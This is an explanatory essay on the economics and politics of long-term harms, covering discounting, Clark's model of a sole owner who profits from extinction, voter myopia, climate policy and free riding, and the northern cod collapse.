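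Some discounting seems justified, mainly because of economic growth. At 2 per cent a year, a trillion dollars of damage a century from now has a present value of about $138 billion. Discounting at that rate can justify spending far less than a trillion dollars now to prevent the damage, but it can't justify doing nothing.

### The rates that governments use

Britain has just lowered its discount rate. For over two decades the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public projects, used 3.5 per cent. That was the sum of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth (with *η* at 1) and 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe.

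Freeman and Groom reviewed the rate for the Treasury and found the growth figure out of date, since it came from 1949 to 1999. They lowered *g* to 1.5 per cent and raised *η* to 1.25. They then subtracted half a point because the possibility of a severe slump makes safe savings more valuable. The total is 1.875 per cent, and they settled on 2 per cent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They added a point for risk because the benefits of a typical public project tend to be largest when the economy is doing well.

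The government adopted the resulting 3 per cent rate in its autumn budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

The Green Book, HM Treasury's appraisal guide, uses lower discount rates for more distant effects. Its earlier schedule applied 3.5 per cent to the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. At those rates, a trillion dollars of damage 100 years from now has a present value of $51 billion. Freeman and Groom recommended 3, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent for the same periods, which would raise the present value to $78 billion.

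They also recommended a special schedule, starting at 1.5 per cent, for a few projects that protect society in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations. On that schedule, the same trillion would be worth $339 billion. Classifying a project as insurance therefore changes its calculated value far more than the half-point cut in the headline rate does.

In the United States, the Biden administration lowered the discount rate for evaluating regulations to 2 per cent in 2023. In 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, under which agencies normally use both 3 and 7 per cent. Because of this change alone, the present value of a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years fell from $138 billion to as little as $1.2 billion.

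### An owner who empties the sea

In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that a resource's sole owner can profit from destroying it. He gave the owner a discount rate, *δ*, whereas the sole owner in the Gordon–Schaefer model valued future profits as highly as present ones. As before, *r* is the animals' growth rate when they are few, *N* is the stock and *K* is the largest stock the sea can support.

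Suppose that catching an animal costs almost nothing. The owner can sell one more and put the money in the bank, where it earns *δ* a year. Or the owner can leave it in the sea, where it raises the yearly growth of the stock by

*r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*).

This return is close to *r* when the stock is very small and drops to zero when the stock is half of *K*. The owner does best by reducing the stock until the two returns are equal, which leaves

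*N* = *K*/2 × (1 − *δ*/*r*).

If *δ* is at least as large as *r*, the formula gives a stock of zero, because even the last few animals would multiply no faster than money in the bank.

The table compares a fish stock that grows by up to 40 per cent a year with a whale population that grows by up to 4 per cent. The sea can support a million tonnes of the fish or 100,000 of the whales.

| Owner's discount rate | Fish left | Whales left |
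|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500,000 tonnes | 50,000 |
| 2% | 475,000 tonnes | 25,000 |
| 5% | 437,500 tonnes | None |
| 10% | 375,000 tonnes | None |

A population of 50,000 whales can sustain a catch of 1,000 a year indefinitely. If the owner kills all of them at once and banks the proceeds at 5 per cent, the interest is worth 2,500 whales a year. A fish stock of 500,000 tonnes, by contrast, can sustain a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year, while the interest from selling it all at once would be worth only 25,000 tonnes a year.

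The whale owner has no rivals and knows exactly what will happen. Property rights would solve the free-rider problem in the open-access fishery, but they do not help here. Only a catch limit, or an owner who values whales for something other than money, would help.

The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own livelihood until he read Clark. He explains that "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea". Real whalers also competed with one another on the open ocean, so impatience and free riding both encouraged them to kill too many whales.

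Clark's result for the whales is less secure if hunting is expensive, because whales, like fish, cost more to catch as they become scarce. If hunting stops being profitable at 20,000 whales, an owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent would keep about 34,000. Sinn (1982) raised this objection to models of profitable extinction, arguing that if the catch from a given effort falls with the stock, as Gordon assumed, even a very slow-growing species should survive. Rising costs don't protect a rare species when ships can take it at little extra cost while hunting a common one.

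Whether an owner gains from driving a species extinct can also depend on the initial size of the stock. Cropper et al. (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the owner's benefit rises less than proportionally with the catch, as it would if large catches lowered the price. The owner then gained from extinction only if the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential and the stock was already small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species needs a minimum population to survive, a sole owner gains from wiping out a small enough stock at any discount rate. Open access can therefore deplete a stock so far that a later owner has no financial reason to rebuild it.

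### Voters and the price of prevention

Politicians may have shorter horizons than owners, since they have to win the next election. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), who found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that US voters reward the president's party for relief after a natural disaster but not for preparing for one.

One study compared federal disaster spending with votes in the country's roughly 3,100 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Its estimates allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

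The government spent in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. The $15 is already discounted at 4 per cent, close to Nordhaus's rate, so ordinary discounting cannot explain why the government spent so little on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra caution that these are averages, so the next project might be worth less than the ones already built.

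Healy and Malhotra's "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" offers only weak evidence that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They rewarded relief payments to individuals but not relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, which arrives just as promptly. This suggests that voters responded more to receiving money themselves than to how soon the relief came. Healy and Malhotra also found similar effects for spending in the last year before an election and in the last three. But that test concerns how far back voters look, and they could still undervalue future benefits.

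Later research suggests that voters do care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked whether disaster prevention or relief should have priority, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, after public attention to Covid had faded, again found a strong preference for prevention.

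People can support prevention in a survey without paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of the disaster-prevention measures that legislatures put to them, compared with 75 per cent of such measures on all subjects. There were only eleven prevention votes, some held soon after a disaster, but they involved real money, including $800 million for flood protection in Texas.

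The two sets of findings are compatible. In the survey and on the ballot, people knew they were choosing prevention. In a presidential election, few voters know what the government has spent on levees, and nobody sees the flood the levees prevented. A president may therefore gain little from prevention even if most voters want it.

Politicians may also misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment with state legislators and the public, found that people cared as much about preparedness as about relief, and that legislators failed to use this support. Information about past losses could increase support for preparedness without predictions of future ones. Such information helps with floods, which many places have already had, but a slow harm produces comparable losses only after it is well advanced.

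## Climate change: scientific warnings, organised opposition and the dispute over free riding

The US government received a written warning about carbon dioxide in 1965, twenty-seven years before the first climate treaty. In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a panel of President Johnson's science advisers estimated that burning fossil fuels would raise carbon dioxide in the air by close to 25 per cent by 2000. They thought this might be enough to change the climate measurably and perhaps markedly. As a remedy, they discussed scattering reflective particles over the sea to send more sunlight back into space, but they did not suggest burning less coal or oil.

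In 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded in a report for the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They looked for an overlooked process that would make the warming negligible and found none. They also warned that the oceans absorb heat slowly and could hide the warming for decades, so by the time people noticed it, much more would be on the way. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave the same central estimate as the Charney report, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

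James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee in June 1988 that global warming had begun. He was 99 per cent confident that the rise in temperature was more than a natural fluctuation, and he attributed it to greenhouse gases. Many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that clear detection would take another decade or more. A government in 1988 could therefore reasonably doubt that warming was already detectable, but it had much less reason to doubt that warming would come.

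### Exxon's own projections

Scientists at the oil company Exxon had reached similar conclusions. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these documents, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of global temperature. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of those projections, typically with outside researchers.

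Supran and his co-authors compared each projection with measured temperatures up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent error margin on the difference included zero. By this test, 63 per cent were accurate when warming was measured per decade, and 83 per cent when it was measured per unit of extra heating from greenhouse gases. The second measure is a fairer test of a model whose physics was right but whose assumed emissions were wrong. On average the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, with a margin of 0.04°C, about the same as independent models of the time.

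Vague projections pass such a test more easily because their error margins are wide. A skill score does not have this weakness. It compares a projection's typical error with the error from assuming that the temperature would not change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of assuming no change).

If a projection is wrong by 0.14°C and assuming no change is wrong by 0.5°C, the projection scores 72 per cent because its error is 72 per cent smaller. Projections from Exxon's own models also scored 72 per cent on average, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023), and the best scored 99 per cent. The forecasts Hansen presented in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

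Exxon did not have secret knowledge that governments lacked. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and academic models produced the same results. Supran and Oreskes had already found that most public communications by Mobil and ExxonMobil on climate change promoted doubt. Their later finding matters because the company stressed uncertainties and disparaged climate models while its own models were performing well, so ignorance does not explain its public position. ExxonMobil rejects this conclusion. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the industry, but they used the IPCC's standard methods on documents that anyone can read.

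### Three treaties and rising emissions

| Year | What scientists or governments did | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions that year, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| **1965** | The US president's advisers warned of a changing climate | About 11 |
| **1979** | The Charney report estimated 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide | About 20 |
| **1988** | Hansen testified that warming had begun | About 22 |
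| **1992** | Framework Convention on Climate Change: a duty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without binding limits | About 23 |
| **1997** | Kyoto Protocol: binding limits for industrialised countries | About 24 |
| **2015** | Paris Agreement: every country sets its own target | About 35 |
| **2026** | A UN summit ended without an overall agreement | 38.2 |

More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990. The Kyoto Protocol did little to prevent this because its limits did not apply to China or India, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement includes nearly every country but lets each decide how much to do. Countries must submit pledges but face no penalty for missing them, which is roughly what Barrett's treaty model would predict for an agreement with so many members.

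The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the temperature goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which reports on the programme's latest assessment, puts greenhouse gas emissions for 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This figure includes methane and other gases, so it is higher than the totals for carbon dioxide alone. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

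UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. In the best scenario it still thinks achievable, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges, if kept in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent, a quarter to a third of what is needed.

UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the scenario in the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The figure is lower because the new scenario starts cuts in 2025 instead of 2020 and allows the temperature to rise further before it falls, not because the world is any nearer to the old goal.

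COP31, this year's UN climate summit, ended in the Turkish city of Antalya on 22 November. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items but not on a joint declaration, because they were divided over fossil fuels (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They say many of those countries were willing to sign without this wording, although they were unhappy about the money on offer and the EU's carbon charge on imports.

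The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and that month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Congress had already cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power in 2025. Even so, the Global Carbon Project expects US fossil emissions to fall by 1.3 per cent this year, mainly because power companies are burning less coal.

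### Few losers, many winners

In climate politics, Olson would expect the fossil fuel industry, as a small group, to organise first. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied Olson's argument to regulation in 1980. He used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for cases where many people benefit from a rule and a few pay for it, as with clean air laws. Somebody has to rouse the public before such a rule is adopted. In "client politics", a few benefit and many pay, as with farm subsidies, and the few usually get what they want with little opposition.

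Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that both patterns describe climate politics from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Environmentalists tried to rouse the public. Fossil fuel companies received subsidies and hardly had to defend them. People who owned vulnerable property, such as houses on low coasts, mostly did not yet know they had something to lose.

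The fossil fuel industry has a large incentive to resist climate policy. Colgan and his co-authors cite estimates that holding warming to 2°C would wipe out $4 trillion of the industry's investments and that five oil companies (BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total) spend over $200 million a year on climate lobbying. If the five own a tenth of the threatened assets, they stand to lose $400 billion, and at 4 per cent interest, postponing that loss by one year is worth about $15 billion to them. A year's lobbying would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of a one-year delay by about 1.3 percentage points.

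Opponents of climate action could delay it by keeping the science looking unsettled. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described this tactic in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A small group of American physicists, several of them prominent in Cold War weapons research, disputed the evidence on a series of hazards, including acid rain, second-hand smoke and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had earlier directed a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. He and two other physicists set up the George C. Marshall Institute. In 1989 the institute published a report that attributed much of the warming to the sun, and it briefed the White House on the report.

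Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted mainly out of conviction. The physicists saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and industry was glad to support them. Companies also made their own plans. One, drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science.

This kind of campaign can succeed by creating doubt, without persuading anyone that the climate is safe. In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments, cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the danger began. Reporters who gave each side equal space also helped make a small group of dissenting scientists look like half the profession.

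It is much harder to tell how many years of delay the campaigns caused. The European Union, where organised denial was weaker, has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by more than a third since 1990, while US emissions are only slightly lower than they were then. But heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1990, and the US population has grown much faster than the EU's, so the comparison overstates the campaigns' effect.

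### Buildings and machines that last for decades

Delaying climate policy is costly because energy equipment lasts so long. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, with $40 to repay construction and $30 for fuel and staff. A solar farm that can deliver power for $50 is cheaper if the coal plant hasn't been built yet. Once the plant is built, the construction money is spent whether or not it runs, so the owner will keep running it as long as power sells for more than $30. If the government waits until then, it may need a much higher carbon price, or an order to close the plant, to achieve what a modest price would have done before construction.

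Economists and engineers use the term "carbon lock-in" for the way existing infrastructure commits societies to future emissions. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their normal lifetimes. That is more than four times the 150 billion tonnes that remain before warming reaches 1.5°C.

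Towns can depend on old equipment as much as companies do. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów in Poland, a city of 60,000 people whose power stations produce a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs the mine and power stations employs 8,000 people. The city venerates St Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button. If the Polish government closed the mine, it would take away much more than a company's profit, and each new plant puts more voters in this position.

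### Whether governments are waiting for one another

Political scientists long treated climate change mainly as a problem of free riding between countries. Keohane and Victor (2016) explain in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy* that global public goods are easiest to provide when one dominant country or a small group takes the lead. Climate change is harder because the two largest emitters, China and the United States, together produced only about a third of the world's net emissions.

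Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger's 2020 paper *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* challenged the view that fear of free riders is the main obstacle to climate policy. If it were, they argued, governments would match their policies to those of other countries and do little until a treaty stopped others from free riding. But in the record they reviewed, governments adopted climate policies whether or not other countries did, and whether or not a treaty was in place. Aklin and Mildenberger concluded that climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict at home, between a policy's winners and losers.

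The Kyoto Protocol is a good example of countries committing to cuts even though another could free ride. When President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty in 2001, the United States, then the world's largest emitter, was free to benefit from everyone else's cuts. The European Union and Japan ratified it the following year anyway, as did Canada, although its economy was closely tied to that of the United States.

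The later history of the Kyoto Protocol gives some support to the view that worries about free riding held back climate action. Japan refused to accept new limits after 2012, and Canada withdrew altogether. Both pointed out that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. But Canada was also far from meeting its target and had a growing oil industry, so its government may have used other countries' inaction as an excuse. The US Senate's motives are also unclear. In 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 to oppose any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The demand for equal treatment sounds like a worry about free riders, but it also gave a respectable argument to senators who were protecting coal mines or car factories.

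The second American departure from the Paris Agreement has not led to a mass withdrawal either. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft of the declaration that failed in Antalya. This is weak evidence against free riding, though, because a country gives up little by staying in the agreement.

#### The reply from Kennard and Schnakenberg

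Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions that do not follow from collective action theory. In its standard models, governments need not copy one another or wait for a treaty. If so, the record Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed cannot show whether free riding matters.

A simple model shows why. Suppose there are *n* identical countries and each tonne of emissions avoided is worth *b* to every one of them. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more, so that a country pays ½*ca*² to cut *a* tonnes, where *c* measures how fast the cost rises. If all countries together cut *A* tonnes, each is better off by

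*bA* − ½*ca*².

A selfish government goes on cutting until one more tonne costs it as much as the tonne is worth at home. The cost of one more tonne is *ca*, so it stops at

*a* = *b*/*c*.

Under this formula, the government cuts the same amount whatever other countries do, even without a treaty. It is still free riding, because the cut that would be best for all the countries together is *nb*/*c*. With a hundred countries, each makes one hundredth of that cut. In the earlier treaty example, no country acted alone because a cut was all or nothing and cost more than it was worth to any single country.

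Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, and their point weakens Aklin and Mildenberger's strongest evidence, but it also makes free riding harder to establish. If the theory allows countries to act alone and to ignore one another, it predicts only that they will do too little, which a theory of distributive conflict also predicts. Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that the evidence for free riding is still missing.

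The model also predicts that a government that considers only its own country's benefit will do very little if the country is small. Sweden accounts for about half a per cent of the world economy. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does €200 of damage worldwide and Sweden suffers in proportion to its economy, its share is about €1. But Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, before there was any climate treaty, and now charges more than €100 a tonne on motor and heating fuels. Swedes may also care about foreigners, and their government may like the revenue, but if so, free riding explains much less of what Sweden does.

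For many years Swedish industry paid only a fraction of the tax that households paid, because the government wanted to protect companies that competed with untaxed foreign rivals.

#### Free riders and obstructors

Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Colgan and colleagues explain this by its position as an oil exporter, since it loses sales whenever anyone burns less oil. A free rider would have welcomed a report that urged other countries to cut their emissions, because it wants them to cut as much as possible.

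Colgan and colleagues divide asset owners, broadly defined, into two groups. Some hold assets that cause warming, such as oil fields or cattle farms, and others hold assets that warming threatens, such as fisheries or coastal hotels. A policy that protects one group reduces the wealth of the other. Because wealth buys political influence, each victory makes the winning group's next one easier. Politics becomes "existential" when a group stands to lose altogether something central to its way of life, as Bełchatów might.

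Unlike a fixed prisoner's dilemma, this theory predicts change over time. As damage increases, owners of threatened property should organise, and there are signs that they have. In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris Agreement. The following year, crab fishers in California sued thirty fossil fuel companies over damage to their fisheries. But signing a letter takes little effort, and many investors own shares in oil companies as well as coastal property. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and accept that assets cannot explain everything. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but fairly favourable to climate policy.

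| | If the main obstacle is free riding | If the main obstacle is distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **What reluctant governments want from others** | Large cuts | No cuts, if they export fossil fuels |
| **Who acts first** | Countries that gain most from their own cuts | Countries where fossil fuel interests are weak |
| **What cheaper clean energy does** | Makes it less costly to contribute | Also creates companies and workers who want climate policy |
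| **What would help most** | Penalties for countries that do not cut | Compensating, dividing or outvoting the losers at home |

Research on public opinion gives some support to the distributive side. Tingley and Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries' cuts. Respondents were more willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as with economic sanctions, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. A foreign government's unconditional pledge made people more supportive of ambitious policy in their own country. A pledge to act if others acted did not, although that is the natural pledge to make if free riding is the problem.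 However, governments negotiate the treaties, and they may worry about competitors more than the public does.

Another test is to compare pledges. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, calculates that the rest of the world has promised between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne the United States has promised. The paper takes this as a sign that American policy can unlock cuts elsewhere. The ratio alone cannot show that, because other countries might have made the same pledges anyway. They also produce most of the emissions. If the United States accounts for 12 per cent, the figure Keohane and Victor gave, the rest of the world would have to promise about seven tonnes for every American tonne just to cut in proportion, and the low end of the paper's range is well below that.

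#### How one problem feeds the other

The two explanations, organised opposition and free riding, are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A steelmaker that pays for carbon when its foreign rivals do not will lose orders to them, so it has good reason to lobby against the carbon price. Inaction abroad therefore strengthens opposition at home, even if ministers never think about free riders. This led to Sweden's lower carbon tax rate for industry. The EU's border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon in goods such as steel and cement, addresses both problems by protecting domestic producers and giving other governments a reason to price carbon themselves.

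*The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, also connects domestic opposition with the failure of international cooperation. It argues that fossil fuel producers bear concentrated costs from climate action, so they lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers, and governments under that pressure then fail to cooperate with one another.

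The failure in Antalya had elements of both obstruction and free riding. The quarrel over whether to name fossil fuels in a declaration makes most sense as obstruction, since a free rider would have lost nothing by accepting the wording. But *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) also reports disputes about who should pay for the transition, which were about sharing a burden.

On balance, distributive conflict explains more of the record so far than free riding does. It accounts for who fought climate policy and why the fossil fuel industry funded efforts to spread doubt about climate science. A free rider would have had little reason to fund them, because it would have wanted others to cut emissions. Free riding may matter more later, when governments have made the cheap cuts and have to decide on expensive ones.

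The answer affects what a government should do next. In *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, Parson recommends starting where fossil fuel companies have little influence, choosing policies that divide the industry, and combining emission cuts with measures that bring immediate benefits. In *Existential Politics*, Green proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to increase the number of people who own clean assets, since they are still fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil assets. Better climate science plays only a small part in both plans.

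### Lower projections and cheaper power

The outlook has improved since the Paris Agreement. According to the draft declaration from Antalya, some projections before 2015 put warming at more than 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans in full. Under current policies, warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026).

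Measuring from 4°C somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. UNEP says the projection was 3 to 3.5°C when the Paris Agreement was adopted, and part of the later decline came from technology that would have become cheaper anyway. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. But progress has stalled recently, since UNEP's estimate for current policies was already 2.8°C in 2025.

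Clean electricity has become much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculated in 2025 that power from a new solar plant cost 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. It found that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant would have.

China shows how far this can change a country's interests. It produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions but also accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions to fall this year by 0.9 per cent in China, 1.5 per cent in the EU and 1 per cent in Japan, and to rise by 4.4 per cent in India. According to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026), the projected global fall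 of 0.4 per cent is within the margin of error, which runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent.

Even a lasting plateau in emissions would not stop warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates. By the IPCC's central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. At this year's total of 43.3 billion tonnes, the world warms by roughly 0.2°C per decade, the rate Exxon's scientists projected. Solar power is now cheaper than power from new coal plants almost everywhere, but not always cheaper than power from coal plants that are already paid for. Emissions from coal are still rising, by 0.6 per cent in 2026.

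## Northern cod: uncertain stock counts and quotas set above advice

Canada's government had far more control over northern cod than any government has over the climate. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament, estimates that after 1977 only about 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was usually outside Canadian waters. Canada set the catch limit for the whole stock and its boats took most of the fish, but the government still had to close the fishery in 1992.

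### Foreign fleets and the 200-mile limit

In the century before 1950, fishers landed about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious damage to the stock. European trawlers then began to fish the offshore banks where cod gather to spawn. Baird, Bishop and Murphy report in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that in 1968, the peak year, boats from twelve foreign countries took about 690,000 tonnes and Canadian boats about 120,000. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans calculated in *Northern Cod* (2005) that fleets caught 8 million tonnes between 1960 and 1975, as much as in the 250 years after 1500.

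An international commission introduced a total allowable catch, the legal limit on landings, in 1973. It had no effect because the limit was set too high: for 1974 it was 657,000 tonnes, and the fleets could find only about 372,000. By 1978 the catch had fallen to 139,000 tonnes.

After Canada extended its fishing limits in 1977, it cut the foreign fleets' share and set low quotas so the stock could rebuild. As the stock grew, companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. The total allowable catch rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. In 1982, a government task force predicted a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

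Foreign boats continued to fish just outside Canada's limit, on the Nose of the Grand Bank. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which regulates those waters, had banned cod fishing there from 1986. The European Community ignored the ban, partly on the grounds that Canada was fishing the same stock inside the limit. This was free riding, but it was too small to explain the collapse. In 1988, Canadian boats took 242,000 of the 269,000 tonnes landed. Even in 1991, when the foreign share was unusually large, it was less than a third.

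Canadian boats also generally landed less than the government's quotas, which were too high. Open access therefore helps explain the decline before 1977 but not the collapse after it.

### The inshore fishers' warning

Inshore fishers work from small boats near the coast, mostly in summer, with traps, nets and lines. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. The inshore fishers suspected that offshore trawlers were taking the cod before it could migrate to the coast.

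In 1986, the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association asked Derek Keats and two other biologists to review the official figures. The biologists concluded that the government's scientists had overestimated the stock and that boats were catching a much larger share of it than intended. The government then appointed a task group under the American fisheries scientist Lee Alverson. In its 1987 report, the group accepted some of the criticism but still said the stock had grown since 1977. In January 1989, the government's scientists put the stock at about two thirds of the task group's estimate.

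The inshore catch recovered to about 100,000 tonnes in 1988 and reached 113,000 again in 1990, so the fishers' warning seemed less convincing while it was coming true.

### Advice, quotas and landings

The government's scientists discovered their mistake in the autumn of 1988 and confirmed it that winter. In *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J and 3KL*, Baird and Bishop (1989) calculated that the catch for 1989 should be 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's limit. On 8 February the fisheries minister set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, a level that would "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its present size. Four days later the government appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, president of Memorial University in Newfoundland.

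| Year | Catch that scientists advised (tonnes) | Total allowable catch (tonnes) | Landings (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1988** | 266,000 to 290,000 | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| **1989** | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| **1990** | Harris review: cut the rate of fishing by at least a third | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| **1991** | 100,000 to meet the long-term target; up to 215,000 "biologically acceptable" | 190,000 | 171,000 |
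| **1992** | 50,000 (advice of June) | 185,000, cut to 120,000 in February | 44,000 |

Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, wrote that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and that the fishery would not survive unless the spawning stock grew. The review panel wanted an immediate cut in fishing and a further cut as soon as possible. But it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival and no sign that "anything drastic or threatening" had happened yet. The minister accepted the report's principles but refused to lower the 1990 catch limit again because of the hardship another cut would cause.

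The 1991 quota was within the official advice, though near the top of the range. *Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990), by CAFSAC, the committee of scientists that advised the government, listed options from 100,000 to 215,000 tonnes. The committee expected a large generation of cod born in 1986 to replenish the spawning stock by 1993.

That optimism lasted into the spring of 1991, when scientists still estimated the stock at more than a million tonnes. The autumn 1990 survey had found few cod in the north, but so many further south that scientists thought the fish had moved. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Bishop, Murphy and colleagues, 1993) reports that the autumn 1991 survey found less than half as many cod as the year before. In June 1992, NAFO's *Report of The Special Meeting Scientific Council* (1992) put the stock at 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes,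 of which only 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes were of spawning age.

The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. About 19,000 fishers and plant workers qualified for emergency payments of at least $225 a week.

### Why the boats' catch rates were misleading

Once a generation of cod has died out, scientists can work out how large it was by adding up the number landed each year and allowing for natural deaths. For fish that are still alive, they have to estimate what share of the stock the boats are catching. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tonnes means a stock of 600,000 tonnes if the boats are catching 25 per cent of it, but a million tonnes if they are catching 15 per cent.

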